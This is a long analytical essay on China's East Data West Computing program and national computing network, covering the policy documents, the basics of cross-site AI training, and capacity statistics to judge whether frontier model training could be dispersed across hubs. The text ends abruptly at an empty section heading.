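# China's national computing network and East Data West Computing as a dispersed base for training frontier AI

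## What the state plan orders, and how one model is trained on many chips

East Data West Computing is a Chinese state program that steers new data centers to eight regions, called national hubs, and sends computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to sites where land and power cost less. The government launched it in full in February 2022. The national integrated computing network, a more ambitious project, has since grown out of it. This planned system links the data centers by fast optical fiber and distributes computing jobs among them under common standards.

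The national computing network and East Data West Computing are primarily economic policies, but they also have strategic implications. Developers train the most advanced AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips that work together, and a country that keeps all those chips in one place could lose them all at once. If China could train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the largest scale of its time, across several hubs, a rival trying to stop the work by force could not destroy all the chips by attacking one place. Whether China could do this depends partly on engineering and partly on what its authorities have told the builders to build.

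### Eight hubs and ten clusters

*National computing network to synergize east and west* (China Daily, 2022) listed the eight hubs shortly after the approvals. Three are in the country's largest coastal economies: the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region around the capital, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, which includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The other five are inland: Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia, and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. The program's name is a little misleading, because the planners also kept a place for data centers close to eastern users.

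Inside the hubs the authorities approved ten national clusters, the zones where the data centers actually go. Gansu is a hub, for instance, and its data centers gather at the city of Qingyang; those of Ningxia gather at Zhongwei. (Engineers use the same word for a group of chips wired together, a chip cluster, which is a different thing.)

The plan involves siting data centers, linking them and scheduling work across them. Siting has moved fastest. Qingyang had no large server hall when it won approval in 2021, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), and five years later planners listed 22 new data center buildings for a single year. The newspaper quotes Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a research body under the government's main planning agency, as calling centralized development "a defining feature" of the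 network. The program spreads computing across China but concentrates it in a small number of very large sites.

Linking means connecting those sites by fiber to the cities that use them. Scheduling means sending each job and its data to a suitable data center, since computing power, unlike water or electricity, stays where the chips are. The scheduler chooses a data center based on how urgent the job is, what the customer will pay and which type of chip it needs. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a standards group for data infrastructure, told People's Daily that remote surgery needs the equivalent of an ambulance lane, while training large models and rendering films can wait in line.

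Under that arrangement, the scheduler assigns each training job to one data center, where the whole job runs. Most of the policy language is about jobs of this kind. Cross-site training, in which a single model is trained on chips in two or more data centers at once, demands far more of the network.

### The policy record, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for the digital economy that proposed new infrastructure for "intelligent computing". The hub and cluster approvals were complete within a few months. A China Daily article in March 2022 called for a body to coordinate the departments involved and warned of "vicious competition" for resources and markets. In October 2026 President Xi Jinping again cautioned against disorderly expansion when he visited Ulanqab, a data center city in Inner Mongolia, according to the newsletter Ginger River.

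Two documents issued in 2023 shifted the program's focus from construction to networking. In October, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and partner agencies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Infrastructure* (2023), which treats calculation, data transport and storage as parts of one resource. The plan also sets out the three official categories of capacity: general-purpose computing, supercomputing, and intelligent computing, which means computing on AI chips. The title of the implementing opinions, issued late in the year under the planning agency's document number, combines deepening East Data West Computing and speeding up the national integrated computing network into one task.

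MIIT's *Action Plan for Computing Interconnection* of 2025 builds on both texts. It takes a cautious approach, with pilots before general adoption and connections before a full network. The goal for 2026 is a fairly complete system of standards, identifiers and rules, along with national, regional and industry platforms that connect the leading companies' public computing resources (those open to outside customers). The goal for 2028 is standardised interconnection of such resources across most of the country, so that users can find free capacity in real time and draw on it on demand.

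Much of the 2025 plan covers technical standards, such as a uniform code for every pool of chips and common interfaces for calling on it. Two passages are more relevant to frontier training. In one, the ministry calls for "mixed training" on clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips of different designs, large enough for models with a trillion or ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This passage doesn't mention how far apart the chips would be. In the other, the ministry calls for research on long-distance networks that lose no data on the way, which would help cross-site training but also many other uses. The ministry does not combine the two anywhere in the plan into an instruction to train one model across several hubs.

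Work on the network sped up in 2026. Early that year, MIIT asked for local connection points. The *Notice on Organizing the Construction of Industry Nodes for National Computing Interconnection* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2026) described a national node already in service, with regional and industry nodes to follow under the same identifiers, standards and rules. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development (2026–2030)*, which sets out the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities, brought the network into the highest level of planning. *Weaving the Fabric of Computing Power* (Zhou, Li and Shao, 2026), a feature for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the outline's references to a "multi-tier" system of computing facilities and a national integrated computing network.

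On April 28 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, named computing as one of six infrastructure networks for priority planning, along with water, the power grid, communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. In June the industry ministry, MIIT, issued guidelines on AI and communications. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports that the ministry asked for faster construction of backbone lines at 400 and 800 gigabits (billion bits) per second and for better routes between the hubs of eastern, central and western China.

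Then, on October 9, Xinhua published the Party Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), a set of general guidelines on technology and growth. The national computing network has one clause in the ninth point, on merging the "real" and digital economies, in a sentence that also covers smart manufacturing, the industrial internet and a national blockchain network. English-language accounts presented the guidelines as a call for the computing network, which is accurate but gives it more prominence than the original does. The clause confirms that the leadership wants the network built but gives no specifications. The national informatization plan reported later that month is similarly brief. Yesky's *National Informatization Plan for the 15th Five-Year Period Issued* quotes an order to speed up the network and to develop computing, power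 and communications together.

On November 26, MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, issued a roadmap for communications to 2030. According to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*, the agencies want links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between computing hubs and areas of strong demand, with trials of 1.6 terabits (trillion bits) per second. They also want computing companies to build clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations, and a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources.

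Those links run from hubs to customers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Explanation of the Implementation Plan for Building the Next-Generation Communications Network* (2026) goes further, listing better network performance within computing centers, on routes into them, and between them. Of these, cross-site training needs only the last, and the ministry gives no figure for it there.

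### What the program is for

Chinese officials give several reasons for all this, and they are mostly the reasons one would expect of an infrastructure program.

The first reason to build data centers in the west is electricity. Data centers use a lot of it, and the west has sun, wind, empty land and a cool climate. At Zhongwei, a 500-megawatt solar station feeds a nearby computing park over four dedicated lines. A manager at China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, told Zhou and colleagues that a site there saves 100 million yuan a year in electricity compared with one on the eastern coast. This is the company's own estimate, and the article doesn't give the facility's size, but nobody seriously disputes that electricity costs are lower in the west.

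The second reason is regional development. The program gives poor provinces an industry and rich ones room to grow. People's Daily's *Governing China Through the Layout of the "Six Networks"* (2026) groups the program with the projects that divert southern rivers to the dry north and send western hydropower to the east. The newspaper reports that Xi expressed the same idea at Ulanqab, saying that a vast country has uneven resources and each region should play to its strengths.

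The state also has an interest in construction itself. *Strengthening Foundations* (Dai and Zhao, 2026), another Xinhua article, describes the six networks as a way to promote investment and stable growth, and cites an NDRC estimate of more than 7 trillion yuan for all six in 2026. According to Global Times, Bloomberg reported in June a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers alone over five years.

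The last reason is the scarcity of good chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a second Global Times report on the November roadmap mentions newer American controls on remote access to them. Meanwhile, many of the chips that China does have sit partly idle. The *Research Report on the Architecture of the Computing Internet* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) describes capacity that users cannot find, move work to or use well. Local governments and companies built computing centers for their own use and to their own standards, which produced what Xinhua's reporters call islands. An executive at the operator of a national supercomputing node in Zhengzhou told Zhou and colleagues that scheduling across centers had raised utilization from below 50 percent to full load. The company sells this service, so its claim of full load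 deserves some doubt, but there is real room for improvement.

A chip shortage is, at least in principle, a reason to split the training of one model between Gansu and Guizhou, because a developer that cannot gather enough chips at one site might want to use chips at several. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences made roughly this argument to Global Times in June, when he said that networked clusters could offset local shortages. Cheap power and regional growth are reasons to put data centers in Gansu, but not to split a model's training between provinces.

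### Whether the planners had attack in mind

The published record contains little evidence that the network was spread out for military reasons, though an outside reader may suspect this because dispersing an asset is an old way of protecting it.

The closest thing to a security doctrine for the network is an October 2026 article by Liu Yunjie in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, translated by Ginger River. Liu is a network scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who leads research at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. He proposes a "high-speed rail for computing power", a high-performance network connecting computing centers across the country, and calls computing power "a matter of national security". He writes that if supply falls short, AI companies, smart manufacturing "and even national defense" will be constrained.

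He argues that China cannot copy the Western approach of relying on ever better chips, because it is still catching up in advanced chips and faces a technology blockade. In his view, this limits the computing power of any single Chinese site, but a good enough network could pool the country's many sites into something like one immense supercomputer. He concludes that China should build such a network and control it independently, which he calls a strategic necessity for digital sovereignty.

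The danger Liu addresses is a shortage of chips, not missiles or sabotage. He wants to connect dispersed sites because the chips are already scattered and each site has too few. He would have less need for the scheme if China could buy or make enough good chips for one site. He also directs a laboratory that works on this kind of network, which may influence how highly he ranks networks among the remedies. The Party's editors at *Qiushi* thought his case worth publishing, but that does not make the article an order.

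One of the 2030 goals in the November roadmap, *Implementation Plan for Building the Next-Generation Communications Network* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), sounds more martial. It calls for an architecture in which several networks work together to withstand damage. The Chinese term, *kanghui*, literally means resisting destruction, and it fits an earthquake or a broken cable as well as a bomb. The plan also lists "bottom-line thinking", an official idiom for preparing for bad outcomes, among its principles.

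In its explanation, under security and resilience, MIIT asks operators to protect important network nodes, grade major facilities by importance and assess their risks. It also wants satellite internet for emergencies, hardened "super" base stations where needed, and regional centers for emergency communications. These measures are meant to keep communications working through a disaster, perhaps including a war. They include no commitment to keep AI training runs going.

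The 2025 interconnection plan has a comparable passage that directly concerns computing. In it, the ministry calls for hot backups (second systems that stand ready to take over), "active-active" operation (two systems carrying the same service at once) and drills, as any bank or cloud provider would use. The stated aim is to keep the platforms that match customers with capacity running smoothly.

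None of these provisions gives survival under attack as a reason for placing AI computing in eight hubs, and neither Liu's article nor the resilience goal amounts to a plan for dispersing AI training against strikes. Public documents cannot fully rule out such a plan, because the Cyberspace Administration marked its version of the roadmap as abridged and a government might well keep such a plan secret. Still, the stated purposes are enough to explain what China is building, and a planner who mainly feared attack would be unlikely to prefer very large clusters. A dispersed base could complicate a rival's plans even if no one designed it for that purpose. Whether it would depends on what the hubs can do together, which depends on how training works.

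### Counting computing power

Chinese capacity figures use PFLOPS. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second, and a thousand PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. These figures are incomplete without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. The same AI chip performs many more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so a data center's stated capacity can differ several-fold depending on the precision used.

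Official figures show how much this can matter. The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report (2024)*, published in 2025, put the country's total computing capacity at 280 EFLOPS, measured at 32-bit precision (FP32). People's Daily's figures of June 2026 imply about 1,900 EFLOPS of intelligent computing alone, but give no precision. Zhou and colleagues report that intelligent capacity grew two and a half times in the year to March 2026, which would put it at about 760 EFLOPS in spring 2025, far above the total for all computing a few months earlier. Capacity could not credibly have grown that much in one winter, so the two series almost certainly count different things, and the most likely difference is precision.

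### Training one model on many chips

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. A network can easily split inference among different cities because users' requests are independent of one another, whereas the calculations in a training run depend on one another.

Training happens in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how wrong its outputs are, and work backward to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The list of those changes is called the gradient. The chips then adjust every parameter slightly and start on the next batch. A frontier training run repeats this a very large number of times, and no step can properly begin until the previous one has finished.

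One chip has far too little memory and speed to train a frontier model, so engineers divide the work among many chips in three main ways, which they usually combine.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. At the end of the step the groups average their gradients. If there are K groups and group k computes the gradient g_k, every group applies the same update:

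w_new = w_old − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K

Here w stands for the parameters and η for the step size. All the copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But at every step, each group must send out a gradient containing one number for each of the model's parameters.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, the successive stages of calculation that each example passes through. Each group of chips holds some of the layers and sends its intermediate results to the next group, and the corrections travel back the other way. Less data usually crosses each boundary than with a full gradient. But the later groups are idle until the first results arrive, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. Engineers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces. With p groups and m pieces, the idle share of the time is (p − 1)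 / (m + p − 1) under ideal conditions, or one fifth for four groups and twelve pieces. Long delays between groups add to the idle time.

Tensor parallelism divides the model even more finely, splitting the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. The chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A common design needs four exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 exchanges, one after another, for each piece of a batch.

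Distance matters because it adds delay. Light in ordinary glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and spending more on equipment does not change that. The cable from Ulanqab to Beijing has a one-way delay of 2.1 milliseconds (Global Times, October 2026), close to the physical minimum for a route of roughly 400 kilometers. CCTV's *Six Networks Join Hands* (2026) puts the delay from Zhongwei to the eastern cities, more than a thousand kilometers away, at 20 milliseconds over the best direct fiber, and describes this as a problem for both training and inference. Engineers in Zhongwei have begun to use hollow fiber, in which light travels faster, between data centers 30 kilometers apart. If each of the 400 exchanges took 20 milliseconds, the chips would spend eight seconds waiting on every piece of a batch. Inside one building, where an exchange might take five microseconds,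 all 400 would take two milliseconds. Tensor parallelism therefore stays within a site, usually among chips only meters apart. The realistic candidates for the long links are data parallelism and pipeline parallelism.

In data parallelism, a delay of 20 milliseconds once per step is trivial compared with the time needed to send the gradient. For a model of 100 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, a gradient with two bytes per number takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Two sites that merge their gradients must each send that much at every step. This takes four seconds on a link of 400 gigabits per second, or two seconds at 800, provided that the job has the link to itself. If the calculation for one step takes ten seconds and the chips wait for the merge, the slower link lengthens the step to 14 seconds.

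Cross-site efficiency is the training speed per chip across sites divided by the speed per chip of the same job at one site. Here it is ten divided by fourteen, or about 71 percent. Liu's article gives a figure of 98 percent for a test at sites 2,000 kilometers apart. Engineers can raise the ratio by compressing the gradient, or by sending the first parts of it while the chips are still calculating the rest. They can also use low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps before the sites merge their results. This greatly reduces traffic, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between merges and the update no longer exactly matches the formula, so the developer has to check that the model learns as well as it would with the exact update.

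Quoted link speeds also assume that no data is lost. Networks send data in packets, and an ordinary internet connection drops some of them when traffic is heavy. Liu cites experiments on traditional networks in which a loss rate above 0.5 percent halved transmission efficiency and one above 1 percent cut it almost to zero. On such a line the four-second merge would take eight seconds or might never finish, so the lossless long-distance networks that interest the ministry would make a practical difference.

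In all these schemes except low-communication training, which merges results more loosely, the chips work in step and must wait for the slowest participant. Suppose that three hubs finish their share of a step in ten seconds and a fourth, with older chips or a busier line, needs thirteen. The step then takes thirteen seconds, and the other three hubs are idle for almost a quarter of that time. Adding a weak site to a strong one can therefore slow the whole run. China's planners are trying to connect a mix of chips over a mix of links, and such a pool loses more time to waiting than a uniform hall of new chips.

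How engineers divide the training across hubs also determines what happens when a hub drops out. With data parallelism, every hub holds a complete copy of the model, so the others can continue with fewer chips once operators remove the missing hub from the averaging. With a pipeline, each hub holds only some of the layers, so losing any hub stops the run until operators reload its layers from a saved copy onto chips elsewhere.

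## What official statistics show about size and location

How much a training run would lose if a hub dropped out depends on the hub's share of China's computing power. Chinese agencies publish a national total every few months, and provinces and cities publish their own figures, so readers can estimate how large the base is and where most of it is located. However, officials mostly count installed machines, and a frontier training run needs much more than those.

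### The national count

China had 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing capacity and 42 large chip clusters at the end of 2025, Global Times reported from the annual review of the National Data Administration (NDA). *China's AI Computing Capacity Ranks Second in the World* (2026), from People's Daily Online's Japanese edition, adds that the agency measured capacity at 16-bit precision (FP16) and that each cluster has 10,000 high-performance accelerators. The agency's figure for the end of 2024, 280 EFLOPS, covered all computing and was measured at 32-bit precision, so much of the apparent, nearly sixfold rise comes from the change in measurement.

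Later counts use the same 16-bit basis, or appear to.

| Date | Intelligent capacity (PFLOPS) | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 782,000 | CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute |
| December 2025 | 1,590,000 | NDA |
| June 2026 | 2,185,000 | MIIT |
| July 2026 | 2,450,000 | NDA |
| September 2026 | 2,592,000 | MIIT |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800,000 | MIIT |

Xinhua's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026) attributes the July figure to an NDA official who spoke at a big-data industry conference in Guizhou on August 29. Linear interpolation between the ministry's June and September figures gives about 2.32 million PFLOPS for the end of July, some 130,000 below the NDA's number. The gap is under 6 percent, but it is larger than the capacity the whole city of Qingyang reported at the end of 2025. The two agencies probably count somewhat different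 sets of facilities.

Growth has also been uneven. The ministry's September total was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, according to a government press conference reported in IT Home's *China Has Built 5.254 Million 5G Base Stations* (2026). That implies China had about 1.05 million PFLOPS in September 2025, and its capacity grew by half in the following three months. New machines probably explain most of that increase. But the ministry also expanded its monitoring platform from ten provinces in August 2025 to all 31 a year later, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *Strong Signals from the Computing Conference* (2026). If the totals draw on that platform, some of the growth could come from existing data centers that had just begun to report.

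Reaching the 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS from the September 2026 level would take growth of about 37 percent a year, which is slower than recent growth. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to spend 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) over the five years on information infrastructure, which includes networks as well as data centers.

Most of the new capacity will probably go to inference rather than training. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research center, expects inference to take 85 percent of intelligent capacity in 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). He puts the total at nearly 10,000 EFLOPS, which would leave about 1,500 for training and everything else, slightly less than all the intelligent capacity China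 had at the end of 2025.

### What the totals leave out

A PFLOPS figure is the sum of every chip's theoretical speed. Nvidia's H100, an American AI chip launched in 2022, has a speed of roughly one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the end-2025 total was nominally equal to about 1.6 million H100s. Two chips half as fast count the same as one H100, but a developer using them has twice as many chips to connect, cool and replace when they fail.

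If each of the 42 clusters had exactly 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, together they would supply 420,000 PFLOPS, about a quarter of the national total. With slower chips, the share would be smaller. So either many of the clusters are much larger than the official threshold of 10,000 chips, or most of the country's AI chips are in smaller installations. Both are probably true to some extent.

Small installations matter little for frontier training. CAICT, in its *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025), judged that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of 10,000 chips. Centers with hundreds of PFLOPS, such as the 400-PFLOPS center in the coastal city of Taizhou, are adequate for inference or for models with about ten billion parameters or fewer. These centers all count toward the total. By September 2026, China had 52 facilities with more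 than 10,000 AI chips each.

Some of China's computing capacity is idle. The industry ministry put overall utilization of computing facilities at 71.4 percent in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). This average conceals a lot of variation. CAICT found in 2025 that workloads differed widely among AI computing centers, with particular trouble at those led by local governments or state-owned platforms.

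Rack occupancy, a separate measure, is the share of a data center's equipment racks that contain servers. Only seven provinces exceed 75 percent, according to United Daily News's *Only Seven Provinces Exceed 75 Percent Rack Occupancy*, which draws on CAICT's provincial analysis of September 2026. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a state newspaper's account of a western center that had filled fewer than half its racks and whose servers were busy less than 30 percent of the time. The center therefore delivered under 15 percent of what it could have with every rack filled and every server busy. It stood more than 20 kilometers outside its city and cost over 30 million yuan a year to run.

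That empty center is a poor guide to the west as a whole. Securities Times's *2026 Comprehensive Computing Power Analysis Released*, drawing on the same CAICT study, reports relatively high rack occupancy in Shanxi, Qinghai and Xinjiang, and the last two are about as far west as Chinese data centers go. The national project counts reported alongside the story of the empty center date from late 2024, before capacity grew rapidly. Xia Zhongmou, chief architect at the chip company Tecorigin, told 21st Century Business Herald that utilization has clearly risen since AI came into wide use. His company benefits from strong demand for chips, but a data center operator at the same conference also described supply as tight.

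Electricity use offers a partial check on capacity figures because metered consumption is harder to exaggerate. Internet data services used 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8 percent, according to IT Home's *China's Electricity Use Rose 3.7 Percent in the First Ten Months*. Intelligent computing capacity grew more than three times as fast in the year to September. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, which would account for part of the difference. Idle or newly counted chips may account for some of the rest, but the published figures don't separate the two.

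China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025 and 15.56 million in June 2026, a rise of 13 percent. Intelligent capacity rose 37 percent over the same period. Builders are evidently putting more computing power into each rack, and so into each building.

Finally, descriptions of existing capacity often include plans. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has passed 125,000 PFLOPS and aims for more than 400,000 by the end of 2026, according to Lian Peng's *From "China's Cloud Valley" to "World Computing Valley"* (2026). Meeting that goal would mean more than tripling its capacity in about a year. Lian's article is otherwise enthusiastic, but it lists utilization and cross-regional scheduling among the things the city still has to improve. China Daily reports that China Mobile's contracted AI data centers exceed 7 gigawatts. That is more than a third of the average power used by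 all of China's computing centers in 2025, which was about 19 gigawatts (170 billion kilowatt-hours over the year), but contracted data centers can't be used for training until they are running.

### Hubs in the east and hubs in the west

By the end of March 2026, more than 80 percent of intelligent capacity was in the eight hubs, People's Daily reported. In August the NDA gave a share of more than 85 percent, but that figure also includes three newly designated zones for developing computing and electricity together, so the increase does not necessarily show a rapid move into the hubs.

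Part of the increase in the hubs' share seems to come from the wider definition. Eighty percent of the March total is about 1.5 million PFLOPS, and 85 percent of the July total is about 2.1 million. The difference is roughly equal to the entire national increase in those four months, which would mean that almost no capacity was added outside the hubs. Both shares are minimums, so this estimate is rough, but it is more likely that the new zones brought in capacity that officials had previously counted as outside the hubs.

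Some very large machines are outside the original eight hubs. Economic Information Daily's *AI Industry Map of 31 Provinces Takes Shape* (2026) reports that China's first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips began operating in Zhengzhou, Henan, which isn't one of the eight. Hubs can also use machines outside their own borders. The Chongqing Municipal Government, in its *Implementation Plan for Building a New Energy-Computing Hub* (2026), wants companies to build clusters of over 10,000 chips at a joint base with Xinjiang, so that machines in the far northwest can serve a hub in the southwest.

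Whatever the exact share in hubs, not all of it is in the west, because three of the eight hubs are in coastal regions. Provincial figures show only roughly how much difference this makes, because they come from different publishers and dates, and most don't state their precision.

| Place | Date | Reported PFLOPS | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei, around Beijing | Mid-2026 | 556,100 | AI chips in use |
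| Inner Mongolia | May 2026 | 297,000 | AI chips |
| Guizhou | End of 2025 | Over 150,000 | All computing, over 90% of it on AI chips |
| Qingyang, in Gansu | End of 2025 | Over 110,000 | Local computing capacity |
| Jiangsu, beside Shanghai | End of 2025 | 65,510 | AI chips |

Hebei has the most intelligent computing capacity of any province by a wide margin. Hebei Daily's *Hebei's Intelligent Computing, First in the Nation!* (2026) takes the province's total from CAICT's September analysis, and that total is about a quarter of the national figure for June. The province wraps around Beijing and promises three-millisecond connections within the capital region. Data centers that connect directly to Hebei's own wind and solar power save about 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so a company there can get some of the west's main advantage, cheap power, while staying close to Beijing.

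Irene and Nick base their critique on an earlier CAICT ranking of provinces, from 2025. It lists, in order, Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of the ten are in the east. Irene and Nick argue that the program mostly pushes data centers to the outskirts of rich cities, as would have happened anywhere.

They also attack the economic case for going west. The NDRC justified the program partly by arguing that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but those costs are small compared with the price of buildings and chips. A ChinaTalk colleague estimates that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of a 400-megawatt facility's total cost over three years. A China Mobile manager quoted by Global Times gives electricity prices of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia and 0.76 to 0.80 yuan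 around Beijing and Shanghai. If ChinaTalk's estimate is about right, that difference saves perhaps 3 percent of the total, which a company could easily lose through delays, staffing problems or a few weeks of idle chips. Skilled staff are scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of data center workers were in north, east and south China.

This is a good argument against the idea that cheap power alone will empty the east of data centers, but it quickly became dated as a description of where the chips are going. Guizhou's capacity nearly tripled in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives Jiangsu 88,290 PFLOPS of all kinds at the end of 2025. On the provinces' own figures, Guizhou therefore had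 far more capacity than Jiangsu, which stood above it in the ranking, though differences in precision might explain some of the gap. By May 2026, Inner Mongolia held about a seventh of the country's intelligent capacity.

AI chips supply most of the computing capacity at the biggest western bases, with 94 percent in Inner Mongolia and, by October 2026, 98 percent in Guizhou. The two writers also cite a trade newspaper's finding, from March 2026, that some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose machines. That may be true of other hubs, and Chongqing's plan does call for much better use of such machines.

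Growth in electricity use also suggests a shift west, though a less dramatic one. Over the past three years, computing in the eight hubs used an average of 39.5 percent more electricity each year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730's *First Annual Report on AI and Energy Development*. The rate was 66.5 percent in Inner Mongolia and 33.3 percent in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub. If those averages compound, Inner Mongolia's share of the hubs' consumption rose by about 70 percent in three years. The trend is weaker in Gui'an, the main data center zone in Guizhou. Data centers there used 41 percent more power in the first ten months of 2026, almost exactly the national rate for data services, so by this measure the zone's national share barely changed.

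Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Qingyang together held at least 540,000 PFLOPS of mostly AI computing, counting Guizhou and Qingyang at their end-2025 levels. Hebei alone reported 556,000 PFLOPS. The west therefore has substantial capacity but is not the center of the system. ChinaTalk is right that the largest single concentration is next to Beijing, but wrong to suggest that the western hubs are only a handful of data centers serving a thinly populated region.

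Continued growth in the west is harder to predict because the motives for building there are partly political. Researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* doubt that data centers do much for local incomes, and Guizhou has one of the heaviest debt burdens of any province, yet construction continues. A province that builds for reasons other than profit can keep building for a long time, but it may also install machines for which there is little need.

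### Dispersal or concentration

The program's effect on dispersal depends on the geographic scale. In 2022, 80 percent of China's computing was in the east, according to the ChinaTalk article. Several inland regions now have large bases, so capacity is more spread out nationally than it was.

The program concentrates computing capacity in individual zones. In August 2025 the head of the NDA said the hubs accounted for over 60 percent of new computing capacity, China Daily (2025) reported, and by the following spring they held over 80 percent of intelligent computing capacity. These figures measure different things, so they don't give an exact increase, but no official series shows the opposite trend. The number of facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips rose from 42 to 52 in nine months, and China Mobile is building data parks that draw a gigawatt or more. Hebei and neighboring Inner Mongolia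 together report about 39 percent of national intelligent computing capacity.

The likely result is a moderate number of very large zones, several of them far from the coast. That is more dispersed than a system built around two or three coastal cities, but much less dispersed than the hundreds of small municipal centers that local governments started in the early 2020s. On balance, the program looks more like concentration, because it discourages those small centers, which were the only part of the system that was ever widely scattered. They were nearly useless for frontier training, however, so losing them barely reduces the dispersal of computing capacity that could train frontier models.

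A developer would have to split a frontier model's training across several hubs if every hub were too small for the run. If one zone is large enough, the developer can train there and treat the others as alternatives.

### Could one zone hold a frontier run?

Qingyang is a useful test because it is a remote western zone with a published figure. The city's capacity exceeded 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The largest published estimate for any training run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers never get the full theoretical speed out of their chips, so suppose that 40 percent of it goes into useful training work. Then the run would take

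5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^20 × 0.4) ≈ 1.14 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 131 days. At the 200,000 PFLOPS that Qingyang expects by the end of 2026, it would take 72 days. On paper, then, one inland city could have carried out the largest run known in 2025 in a little over four months, with no help from any other hub.

In practice it could not simply have done so, because 110,000 PFLOPS is a citywide total and no one operates it as a single machine. The published figure also comes without a stated numerical precision. If local officials counted 8-bit operations, which many AI chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a 16-bit training run would take 263 days. The total may also include some general-purpose machines, which are of little use for training frontier AI.

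The chips sit in many buildings with different owners and tenants. A run that used several of these buildings would strictly count as cross-site training, although a few kilometers of fiber would add only microseconds of delay. It would be harder for the developer to get enough fiber between the buildings and to persuade the owners to connect their machines and hand over control of them for months. The chips are also likely to be of several makes and ages, which would slow the whole run.

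Most of Qingyang's machines are also used for other work. If they were as busy as the national average, fewer than 30 percent would be free, and with 30 percent the same run would take about 438 days. A government that gave the run priority could free the rest, but everyone who had rented them would lose access.

Only a well-run cluster can reach the assumed 40 percent. Wang Yue of CAICT, in remarks carried by United Daily News, says the same hardware yields quite different amounts of effective computing depending on how engineers divide the job, manage congestion, recover from faults and balance the load. A poorly run pool operating at 20 percent would need 263 days, even if every chip were available and every figure were correct. The estimate also covers only the final run, but a developer needs chips for the experiments and failed attempts that come before it.

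However, adding a second hub a thousand kilometers away would solve none of these problems. Mixed chips, divided ownership and busy machines are just as common there, and the long link adds difficulties of its own. Nominal capacity alone therefore doesn't force a Chinese developer to split a run of this size between hubs. A developer might have to split the run if no single owner can bring together enough suitable chips in one zone, but the capacity statistics don't measure this.

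A run ten times the size, at the same 40 percent, would occupy all of Qingyang's end-2025 capacity for about 3.6 years, or all of its planned end-2026 capacity for about two years. To train that model within a few months, a developer would have to use several zones or wait until one had grown several times larger.

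## How the network shares computing today

The national integrated computing network's schedulers normally place each job entirely in one data center, so the network does not usually help a developer that needs more chips than one zone can spare. CAICT's *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a city platform in Shenzhen found chips in Guizhou for a start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the start-up trained its model on them.

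To run one training job across several data centers, a scheduler must start it in all of them at the same moment, and stop and restart it in all of them when one fails. A scheduler that places thousands of jobs a day, each in a single center, may have none of the tools to do this.

### From free chips to a bill

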